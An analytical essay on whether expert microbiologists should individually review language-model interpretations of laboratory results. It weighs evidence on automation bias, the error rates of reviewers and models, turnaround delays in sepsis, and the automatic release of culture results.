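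Better inputs do not help when nobody has recorded the deciding fact. Whether a coagulase-negative staphylococcus is a contaminant may depend on how the patient looks today, or on a second set of blood cultures that nobody has taken yet. Unlike a model that only reads the record, a microbiologist can phone the ward, ask for another sample or repeat a test. An expert may also notice that the question is wrong. Schwartz and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT was asked for tablets to send home with a patient who had "*Streptococcus aureus*" in the blood. No such species exists, but ChatGPT questioned neither the name nor the plan to discharge the patient.

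This seems the strongest argument for expert review, but software agents can already send messages and order tests, so a hospital could let one ask the ward for missing details. The argument also works only if the reviewer investigates, because a microbiologist who just reads the draft and signs it has no more facts than the model was given.

### Errors that spread, and errors that every laboratory shares

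A wrong comment on one report may harm one patient, but a false outbreak alert can close a ward, and a mistaken entry in a surveillance database can mislead people who never see the original result. It makes sense to check first when the harm is hard to undo. Gorenshtein and colleagues give an example from hospital surveillance, where staff count catheter-associated urinary infections using standard rules that are not meant for diagnosis. If a doctor mistakes a model's label for a diagnosis, the patient may receive antibiotics for harmless bacteria in the urine. Gorenshtein and colleagues want someone to confirm symptoms before anyone acts on the label.

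Delay can also do lasting harm. If cases double every three days, waiting two days for approval lets an outbreak grow by about 60%. Moving a patient to a single room is easy to reverse, but a public warning about a food product is not, so the risk of irreversible harm is a much stronger reason to review the warning.

Using one model in many laboratories creates a different problem. Suppose fifty laboratories interpret a new resistance pattern independently, and each has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. On average one laboratory will be wrong, and the chance that five or more are wrong is about 0.3%. If all fifty instead rely on one model with the same 2% chance of error, the average is still one, but the chance that all fifty are wrong together is 2%.

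Such an error would be hard to spot by comparing laboratories, because they would all make it. In surveillance data, it could look like a real change in the bacteria. It could also appear overnight, because companies update their chatbots without notice, as Schwartz and colleagues point out. Checking one model with another may not help much if both learned the same mistake, as GPT-4's approval of the meningitis plan suggests.

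The closest real example is a different kind of AI, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that predicts sepsis from patients' records. Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, describe a large outside evaluation in which it caught only 33% of cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. This was much worse than the vendor's documents suggested. Any hospital that trusted those documents was exposed to the same weakness, although the program's accuracy probably varied between hospitals.

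Local microbiologists can catch a shared error if they look at the evidence before they read the model's conclusion, but each sees only a few of the cases. An error in one of every 2,000 reports would occur five times a year in a laboratory that issues 10,000 reports annually, and 1,000 times across 200 such laboratories. Five cases may look like unrelated mistakes, so laboratories would also need to pool their corrections. Shared errors are easier to correct than the different bad habits of fifty microbiologists, because a single fix can correct them everywhere.

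### Someone to answer for the result, and someone able to judge it

Another argument for requiring approval is that a patient harmed by a wrong report should be able to hold someone accountable, and a model cannot bear responsibility. On this view, a qualified person should accept each conclusion before anyone uses it. The American Medical Association takes a similar position on medicine as a whole. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop."

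But responsibility requires a named person or company, not necessarily a microbiologist's signature on each report. Laboratory directors already answer for routine results that software releases without their approving each one. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra have proposed a licensing system for clinical AI that ties liability to autonomy. As Medical Dialogues summarises it, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for high-risk functions, while the developer would be liable for lower-risk functions that the model performs on its own.

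The argument from skill is that microbiologists learn to interpret results by doing it, and will lose the skill if models do all the interpreting. Laboratories will need that skill when a new resistance mechanism appears, the software fails, or someone has to audit the model. Laboratory machinery can cause a similar problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automation and artificial intelligence in the clinical microbiology laboratory*, warn that when an automated line breaks down, working by hand may be slower or no longer possible.

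Approving drafts may not preserve microbiologists' skill at interpretation, because agreeing with a finished interpretation is easier than producing one. Regularly interpreting cases without the model would maintain that skill more directly, even in a laboratory that releases most outputs without review.

### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection to mandatory approval concerns sepsis, because results may arrive when no microbiologist is there to approve them. In *When Hours Matter*, Corbella, Petazzoni and colleagues (2026) studied a 900-bed hospital in Pavia, Italy, that introduced night shifts in its laboratory. In 2019, when the laboratory worked 12 hours a day, a blood culture bottle that turned positive at night waited a median of 7.5 hours for a Gram stain result. With night shifts, the wait eventually fell to 1.7 hours. More than half of positive bottles turned positive at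 night. If every interpretation needed a microbiologist's approval and none was on call, much of that delay could return. Most laboratories could not easily provide night cover, since only 12% of European laboratories report blood cultures around the clock, according to *Diagnostic Approaches to Invasive Candidiasis*.

Corbella and colleagues cite an estimate that survival in sepsis falls by 7.6% for every hour without appropriate antibiotics, but they had no data on deaths in their own hospital. The estimate also does not apply directly to delayed reports. A delayed report matters most when the broad-spectrum antibiotics a patient is already receiving are not working.

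Randomised trials of faster tests fit this explanation. The FAST trial compared rapid with standard susceptibility testing in patients with Gram-negative bacteria in the blood. Its main analysis covered 850 patients at seven medical centres in Greece, India, Israel and Spain, according to ARLG, a research network on antibacterial resistance. Wang and colleagues report that rapid testing led doctors to adjust antibiotics 14 hours sooner. But the probability that a patient given the rapid test did better than one given the standard test was 48.8% (95% CI 45.3 to 52.4%), where 50% would mean no difference. In another trial, a rapid molecular test cut the time to the first effective change of antibiotics from 64.5 to 23.2 hours but did not change 30-day mortality.

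Patients with carbapenem-resistant infections had more to gain from rapid testing, which cut their time to effective treatment from 28 to 9.5 hours in the FAST trial. A few hours of review would therefore probably do little harm to most patients but could matter a great deal to those with highly resistant infections. A wrong interpretation is also most dangerous for these patients, so both rushing and waiting put them at high risk.

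The delay that review adds depends partly on how a laboratory organises it. Wang and colleagues describe an AI system for reading culture plates that lengthened the time to a report unless staff also reorganised their review. Other delays can be much longer. In Western Australia, the median time to a final report was 103 hours for blood cultures from regional areas and 70 hours for urban ones, according to *Pre-analytical barriers to blood culture completion in a large laboratory network*. Ten minutes of expert review would add little to these times, but waiting overnight for the expert would add a noticeable delay.

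### Where there is no expert to ask

Mandatory approval works only where someone qualified is available. Elsewhere, the rule could leave a doctor with raw results and no interpretation, and an interpretation from a model that makes some mistakes might still be better than none.

Schwartz and colleagues anticipated this argument in 2023, noting that about four in five US counties had no infectious disease physician. They feared that hospitals would use chatbots to excuse poor care, for example by keeping a patient who should go to a larger hospital. They pointed out that specialist consultations improve outcomes in several serious infections, and that nobody had shown this for a language model. They also considered it especially dangerous for users to ask a model about matters outside their own expertise, because they are unlikely to notice a mistake.

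That reply is convincing where doctors can phone a specialist or transfer the patient to one, but weaker where they can do neither. Hanna and Medford (2025), in *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, see AI agents as a way to extend specialist knowledge to small US hospitals and to poorer countries, with central teams supporting distant sites. Where no specialist is available, a fair test would compare patients whose doctors have the model with patients whose doctors have only the raw results, rather than comparing the model with a specialist.

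### When the reviewer is the weaker judge

Experts make mistakes too. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a study by De Vito and colleagues in which GPT-4, four infectious disease specialists and four senior trainees answered questions about bacterial infections. GPT-4 and the doctors each got about 70% of the true-or-false questions right. GPT-4 answered open questions more completely and accurately than the doctors, but it had trouble recognising resistance mechanisms and tended to recommend older, more toxic drugs.

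The 2026 paper *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* concludes that because people and models make partly different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's, even if the model is more accurate overall. This is true, but the reviewer must be able to tell which of the two is right.

A simple formula shows what this requires. Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

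*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces the total number of errors as long as the reviewer makes fewer than about 2.6% of the correct outputs wrong. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that the reviewer could change. This calculation counts all errors equally. Review could still be worthwhile if it prevented false "susceptible" reports but led to a few more unnecessarily broad prescriptions.

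The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture investor Vinod Khosla and others make a similar point in the most prominent argument for autonomous AI, an opinion piece published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. In the text posted by Khosla Ventures, they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, having people correct it is likely to make the results worse. They also expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills. Khosla invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in the question, but the argument still deserves an answer.

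Their evidence includes an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, adding a person improved the results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. They also cite a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. That suggests the doctors added little, but it does not show that they did harm. The design of some comparisons also favoured the AI. Physicians Practice (2026) notes that in one study a Microsoft system competed with doctors who could not use textbooks, the internet or colleagues. The gap was smaller in a comparison on 461 real cases, where an AI system's treatment recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and doctors' in 67.1%.

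In microbiology, the main weakness of the argument against requiring approval is its assumption that AI alone is better than specialists. Studies have not yet shown that it is consistently better at interpreting results for real patients, although most tested old models. Experiments that give the specialist and the model the same information also can't measure the value of the specialist phoning the ward.

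Review can also fail because the reviewer barely looks. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes law professor W. Nicholson Price II's argument that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate medical AI, and that regulation should not depend on them. Clinical microbiologists have the expertise, so for them time is the bigger concern. In the formula, a reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate stays the same. The report still arrives later, and the doctor may trust it more because an expert has signed it.

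Hanna and Medford, both infectious disease physicians, favour supervision that varies with the task. They would let AI handle simple, well-defined jobs, such as flagging inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions, and leave final decisions in complex cases to clinicians. Their example is the microbiology laboratory, which automated its work in stages under strict standards and continuous oversight. Laboratories already accept some errors from automated susceptibility tests. Wang and colleagues put the usual limit for false "susceptible" results at 1.5 to 3%, depending on the standard and the organisms. Demanding perfection from a language model would therefore be inconsistent, but a laboratory would have to test a fixed version of the model on a defined task.

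### Needed now, or always?

Many supporters of review argue only that it is needed now. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to limit the use of models in medical decisions "until improved iterations undergo rigorous clinical validation", and expected models to imitate experts across a range of consultations before long. A clinical microbiology column, *Marginal notes, June 2025. Artificial Stupidity* (2025), said that AI could not yet responsibly handle the unusual cases that fill a laboratory's day, but that this would soon change. Ang and colleagues, however, say that future use should keep a human in the loop, and they give no condition for ending this requirement.

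*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that a physician's judgement will always be needed, because a model's sensitivity and specificity describe groups of patients and can't establish whether a particular positive result is true or false. But physicians also learn from groups of past patients, and they have error rates of their own. Even a laboratory's S category only means that a drug will very probably work. Nobody can be certain about an individual patient, but it doesn't follow that a person will always judge better than a model.

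If the main reason to require approval is that the model makes errors, the requirement should end for a given task once the model does at least as well as experts on real, unselected cases and continues to do so in the laboratories that use it. Someone would still have to look for errors that the model repeats everywhere and find out what the record leaves out, but neither job requires an expert to approve every report.

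Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a licensing proposal that would make the change gradual. A model would first have to match the median human score on medical licensing exams, then work for a period with clinicians reviewing its cases. It would then be licensed for a limited set of tasks in one setting, with renewal every year or two. For microbiology, the supervised period would matter more than the exam, because models have done much worse with patients' records than with tidy questions. The JAMA article predicts autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030. According to epocrates, however, liability rules still assume that a person is supervising.

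## Do expert reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Expert reviewers catch some of a model's mistakes, but the share varies widely. When software searched stool samples for parasites, a trained operator corrected about nine in ten of its errors. Primary care doctors who edited AI-drafted messages caught a third of the errors in them. Reviewers also change some correct answers to wrong ones, which matters more as models improve. Most of the evidence on language models comes from doctors diagnosing invented patients, and the closest microbiology studies are of software that reads microscope images. These figures are therefore only a rough guide to how well a microbiologist would review a written interpretation.

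### When review adds more errors than it removes

With *e* again as the model's error rate, *c* as the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* as the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, the error rate after review is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is those the reviewer adds. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of errors and makes 1% of correct reports wrong. The table shows what this reviewer would do to 10,000 reports from two models. One model is wrong 4.3% of the time, as GPT-5 was in the test by Sprockel Díaz and colleagues, and the other is wrong 1% of the time.

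| | Model wrong 4.3% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 430 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 258 | 60 |
| Correct reports the reviewer makes wrong | 96 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 268 (2.7%) | 139 (1.4%) |

Review removes more than a third of the errors in the weaker model's reports but increases the errors in the better model's reports by about 40%. For this reviewer, the break-even point is a model error rate of about 1.6%, below which review adds more errors than it removes. A laboratory that introduced review for good reasons could therefore find that it does more harm than good after a model upgrade, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

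The reviewer's skill at spotting errors might also change. If newer models stop making the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will probably be harder to notice, and *c* will fall. A reviewer who comes to trust the model may also overrule it less often, which lowers both *c* and *f*. A lower *f* can have a large effect. If the reviewer made only 0.1% of correct reports wrong, review would halve the better model's error rate, to 0.5%. Having reviewers recheck the measurement before they change a conclusion might achieve this.

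An *f* of 1% is plausible for a microbiologist, though direct measurements are scarce. *Comparison of an Automated Plate Assessment System (APAS Independence) and Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which panels of microbiologists read urine culture plates and disagreed on 1.5 to 5.5% of colony counts. In the Zurich test of GPT-4, the microbiologists wrongly reported a resistance mechanism in about 1 to 3% of the isolates that lacked it. But these microbiologists had no suggested answer, and someone who sees a correct draft would probably overrule it less often than these rates.

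### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It can also lead people to overlook something because the machine did not mention it. The bias occurs in ordinary practice with much older software too. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

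A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether a language model's errors would mislead doctors. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

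Doctors offered error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors for whom some recommendations contained errors. The second group was also offered sound advice in three cases. If they did as well as the first group on those three, they were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That is close to the 60% in the worked example, although some doctors may have avoided the errors by not consulting the model.

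The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that compared people with and without AI advice. Correct advice made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been unaided.

Editing a draft is closer to what a microbiologist would do when approving a report. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed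 that the drafts were trustworthy.

If microbiologists did no better, with a *c* of one third and an *f* of 1%, review would lower a 4.3% error rate only to 3.8%. If the model was wrong less than about 2.9% of the time, review would add more errors than it removed. Reviewers might be even less alert when errors are rarer than in the simulation, where more than a fifth of the drafts contained one.

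Specialists may be harder to mislead. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with only 20 residents, found that more training greatly reduced the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. Biased answers from the model removed much of the benefit. The figures for primary care doctors are probably too pessimistic for a clinical microbiologist reviewing susceptibility results, who is working within a specialty. They may be about right for a hospital that asks a general physician to approve the model's interpretations because it has no microbiologist.

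### Reviewers in the microbiology laboratory

The most encouraging result comes from parasitology. In *Performance of the Techcyte AI-based image analysis system for coproparasitological diagnosis*, Rubio Maturana, Sulleiro and colleagues (2026) tested software that searches scanned stool slides for parasites, using an image classifier rather than a language model. On its own, the software was right on 109 of 147 positive specimens but only 2 of 31 negative ones, largely because it mistook debris for parasites. After an operator who did not know the original diagnosis reviewed the objects it had detected, the results agreed with conventional microscopy for 171 of the 178 specimens.

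The number of errors fell from about 67 to 7, so the operator must have corrected roughly 90% of them. Two of the remaining seven may not be errors at all, since the operator found parasites that the original microscopy had apparently missed. In the other five, the original microscopist had seen parasites that the software failed to detect. (The software examined a different slide from the same specimen, so some of these parasites may not have been there to find.)

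The operator was checking pictures, and a trained person could tell at a glance whether one showed a parasite. It is much harder to notice what the software has left out. A reviewer who reads only a language model's summary has the same problem when the summary omits a resistance gene.

Reviewers who remove a model's false alarms can also overrule correct results. *AI-Supported Digital Microscopy Diagnostics in Primary Health Care Laboratories* (von Bahr, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which people checked the positive results of software that looks for malaria parasites in blood. The check raised specificity by 29.5 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 0.9 points. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them with malaria, this would remove about 236 false alarms and lose about two real infections. The check does more good than harm unless missing a case of malaria is more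 than a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, which it could be if the patient goes home without treatment. Checking only the positive results also can't recover infections that the software missed.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

The JAMA article in favour of autonomous AI relies partly on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments. Few of the experiments resemble laboratory work, and some used students or paid online workers. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a reviewer would.

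The researchers measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

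One experiment in the analysis illustrates this because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone were right 55% of the time about the reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. They were right 81% of the time about the birds, and with the AI they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, microbiologists should help most on tasks where they still outperform models, such as working out what a particular patient needs.

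The pattern has held for generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report an October 2026 update that AI agents carried out with little human involvement, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Across the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers did only small checks of the agents' work, but the result closely matches the 2024 analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies.

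People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, and those with conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning. The doctors must often have ignored good answers or never asked for them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance.

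In infectious disease, the best evidence for combining doctors with AI comes from a randomised trial of patients with *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Caliman-Sturdza and colleagues report that software predicted resistance from mass spectrometry a day earlier than usual, and that 14-day mortality was 11.5% with the software and 15.1% without it. The trial shows that AI can help doctors, but it didn't test whether doctors improved on the AI, because no patients received treatment based on the software's prediction alone.

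### How a fluent answer could mislead an attentive reviewer

Giacobbe, Grossi and colleagues argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Shared Reasoning Fragility in Clinician-Chatbot Interactions* that a chatbot could mislead doctors who are still thinking hard, as well as the inattentive reviewers that the term "automation bias" suggests. Doctors usually consult older decision software after they have done most of their own reasoning. They may talk to a chatbot from the first symptom to the choice of drug, and its answers could influence which possibilities they consider. Giacobbe and colleagues call the resulting instability "shared reasoning fragility". Unlike hallucination, it could occur even when everything the chatbot writes is true.

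One of the paper's examples is a real patient with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood and signs of a skin infection and possibly pneumonia, whose case other researchers had given to GPT-4. The model recommended continuing amoxicillin–clavulanate because it covers skin and lung infections well. The drug is not the best choice for *S. aureus* in the blood, although the reasoning sounds reasonable. The model's plan also left out a chest X-ray, and the researchers who published the case did not point this out. When Giacobbe and colleagues gave GPT-4o an invented case of pneumonia, its plan broadly followed guidelines but did not include a check for antibiotic allergies, and they did not immediately notice the omission.

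Giacobbe and colleagues call their framework "purely theoretical" and say that the examples are not evidence for it. Doctors also overlook allergies when they don't use a chatbot. To test the idea, researchers could compare how many necessary steps doctors omit with and without a chatbot. If the idea is right, a microbiologist who has discussed a case with a model at length would be a poor choice to review that model's conclusion, and a colleague new to the case would be better.

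### Do reviewers lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that working with AI erodes experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, where some doctors use software that highlights possible polyps on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

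The comparison was not randomised, and the two groups of patients differed. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain the decline. But the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking for growths, which can affect how many they find. It also covered too short a period to show whether the decline lasts.

A longer study, described in the 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it even without the software, and the others' performance did not change. However, the research team included developers of the software, and none of the doctors were beginners.

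Skill loss is therefore possible but not established, and spotting a polyp on a moving image is quite different from interpreting a resistance profile. If microbiologists did lose skill, they would miss more of the model's errors and wrongly change more of its correct answers. A laboratory could check for skill loss by having its microbiologists interpret some cases without the model every year and comparing their scores over time.

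### What helps reviewers

AI training alone doesn't seem to be enough, given how the doctors in Pakistan did after their 20-hour course. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific aid. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

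This is good evidence that a warning about a particular output can help, though the confidence interval includes very small benefits. The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so either could explain the benefit. The ratings came from three other language models, so the approach is limited by how well those models detect errors.

The microbiologist could also record a conclusion before seeing the model's. This makes any disagreement visible and prevents the model's draft from influencing the first judgement. Sánchez describes forming a view first as part of using AI well, but presents it as a concept, not a tested remedy. Recording a conclusion first also takes longer than reading a draft, so a laboratory might reserve it for cases where an error would do the most harm.

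Reviewers also need evidence they can check quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This supports putting the MICs, the plate photographs and the relevant guideline passage next to each claim. A model's explanation of its answer is a weaker safeguard. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations, but the researchers call this finding exploratory.

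Workload probably also affects how well experts catch mistakes. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Well-designed AI can reduce how much experts have to read. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, in which AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and cancers that came to light between screenings were no more common. The trial did not test a limit on the number of images per radiologist, so it does not show how many reports a microbiologist can review properly in an hour.

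Laboratories can test their own reviewers by planting errors in some drafts, as in these trials, and then removing any missed errors before the reports go out. Telling reviewers what they missed might also make them more alert, though the trials didn't test that. Fifty planted errors would give a rough estimate of *c*. If reviewers caught 30, their true catch rate would probably lie between 45% and 74%.

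Estimating *f*, the share of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly change, takes more work because another expert has to judge whether each change to a correct draft was a mistake. If reviewers wrongly changed 5 of 500 correct drafts, *f* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3%. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would then break even at a model error rate somewhere between about 0.5% and 3.7%, so a laboratory whose model is wrong 1% of the time couldn't tell whether review was helping.

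## Which outputs need individual review, and which can be released and sampled?

An output needs individual review when a mistake could do serious harm and an expert has a good chance of catching it in time. When mistakes are rare and do little harm, a laboratory can release the outputs immediately and check a random sample. On reasonable assumptions, an expert should review any conclusion that an isolate resists carbapenems, but not every comment on a negative urine culture. Some laboratories already release negative culture results without anyone looking at them, but they first tested their software on large numbers of specimens. A language model that writes free text is harder to test this way.

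### Sorting tasks by risk

Ang and colleagues sort the uses of language models in microbial genomics into six levels of risk.

| Risk | Use |
|---|---|
| Low | Explaining terms and concepts |
| Low to moderate | Improving the wording of a manuscript |
| Moderate | Summarising research papers, writing code, explaining predicted gene functions |
| Moderate to high | Interpreting the mix of microbes in a sample |
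| High | Interpreting resistance or virulence genes |
| Very high | Inferring treatment, outbreak risk or a public health response |

The task levels are based on six criteria: how much harm a wrong output could do, how much biological inference it involves, how far it depends on current databases, how reproducible it must be, how likely the model is to hallucinate or overinterpret, and how much the task needs expert review. The last criterion is circular, because a level that depends partly on the need for expert review can't also be the reason for requiring it. The levels are also qualitative and haven't been tested against real errors.

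The levels are still a sensible guide to what to review first, and each has its own safeguard. Code is given a test run, and a research summary is checked to confirm that the cited papers support its claims. But the levels classify whole tasks, and outputs within a task can differ greatly in risk. Advice to a doctor is rated very high risk, whether it concerns last-line antibiotics for sepsis or repeating a urine test if symptoms persist. The criteria also leave out whether a reviewer would notice a mistake.

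### What laboratories already release

Laboratories have long used autoverification for chemistry and blood tests, where most results are numbers. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a system with 11 categories of rules, which check, for example, whether a result lies outside set limits, differs too much from the patient's previous one or comes from a damaged sample. The system holds any report that triggers a rule and releases the rest.

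Microbiology fits this scheme less well. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2019) excludes microbiology from its recommendations, and the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute reaffirmed the guideline without changes in 2025. Most culture results are descriptions, so there is often no normal range or earlier value to compare them with.

A hospital laboratory in Taiwan wrote nine rules for releasing the names of bacteria identified by mass spectrometry (Ou, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Benefit analysis of the auto-verification system of intelligent inspection for microorganisms*). Of 70,044 identifications, 68.2% passed, and the average time to a preliminary report fell from 35.2 to 31.9 hours. The rules held back species that mass spectrometry cannot reliably tell apart, and isolates already confirmed as drug-resistant.

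About 81% of the held results failed one rule, which compared the species with the colony appearance entered by a technologist. Technologists sometimes deliberately left the appearance blank because they suspected a second strain, so the rule also gave them an easy way to request a manual check. Staff validated the system with simulated results and then real samples, checking each release and hold against the rules. This shows that the software followed the rules, which is easier than showing that the rules released only correct species names.

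Software that reads culture plates has been tested more directly. In *Evaluation of PhenoMATRIX® PLUS for the culture-based rectal screening*, Cherkaoui, Renzi and colleagues (2025) tested one such program in Geneva on swabs from patients who might carry resistant bacteria. Technologists read all 22,585 plates without seeing the software's results, and an independent reader reviewed the disagreements. The software classified 2,158 of the 4,517 specimens as negative and missed none that needed follow-up. In routine use, it now sends negative results to a second program, which validates them and updates the patient's file.

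Two other studies had similar aims. *PhenoMATRIX™ for the screening of Group B Streptococcus (GBS) carriage* covers a bacterium that pregnant women can pass to their babies, and *Evaluation of WASPLab Software To Automatically Read chromID CPS Elite Agar* covers urine cultures.

| Test | Positives missed | Negatives sent to a person unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant bacteria, rectal swabs | 0 of 1,765 | 594 of 2,752 (22%) |
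| Group B streptococcus | 0 of 108 | 71 of 722 (10%) |
| Urine cultures | 2 of 1,015 | 170 of 566 (30%) |

In all three studies, the software raised many false alarms but missed very few positives. That balance works well when a person checks every positive anyway. *Laboratory Automation in Clinical Microbiology* describes the same pattern on more than 100,000 plates tested for vancomycin-resistant enterococci. The software missed no positives, but only 38% of its positive calls were correct. The review concludes that laboratories can report such negatives without human help.

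Manual reading is also imperfect. *Evaluation of PhenoMATRIX and PhenoMATRIX PLUS for the screening of MRSA* cites a study of 57,690 swabs in which software found methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) in 153 specimens that people had read as negative.

Automatic release can also save time. *Improving turnaround times with artificial intelligence in microbiology* (Davidson, Heinstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in Halifax, Canada, that began to release negative urine cultures automatically. The share of final reports out within 17 hours rose from 8.3% to 24.9%. The share was 7.3% when the laboratory used the software only to sort plates for staff to review, so the gain came from the release step. Average reporting time in Halifax fell by about 80 minutes. But a second laboratory, in Ontario, cut its average by more than five hours without automatic release, after it started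 reading urine cultures during the day as well as in the evening. These were before-and-after comparisons, and one of the researchers works for the software's manufacturer.

ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, allows laboratories to release results automatically under certain conditions. According to the *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, a laboratory must approve the release criteria, validate them before use and verify them again after changes that could put patients at risk. It must also be able to identify results held for manual review, trace who reviewed them and suspend automatic release quickly. NATA lists no maximum error rate, so each laboratory has to choose and defend its own.

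### Why language models are harder to test

The Geneva software can give only three answers: no growth, negative or "send to reader". The laboratory can count how often each is wrong, and it releases only the first two. A written comment can be wrong in its facts, its emphasis or what it leaves out, so no list of possible errors is complete. The model could instead choose from comments that microbiologists have already approved. The laboratory could then measure how often the model picks the wrong one, much as with a plate reader, and hold any case that no approved comment fits.

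Language models also give variable answers, as the GPT-4 agent did in the Zurich test. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) advises laboratories to standardise and document the prompt and the settings that control text generation. This should reduce the variation, but a laboratory would still need to run the same cases several times to measure what remains.

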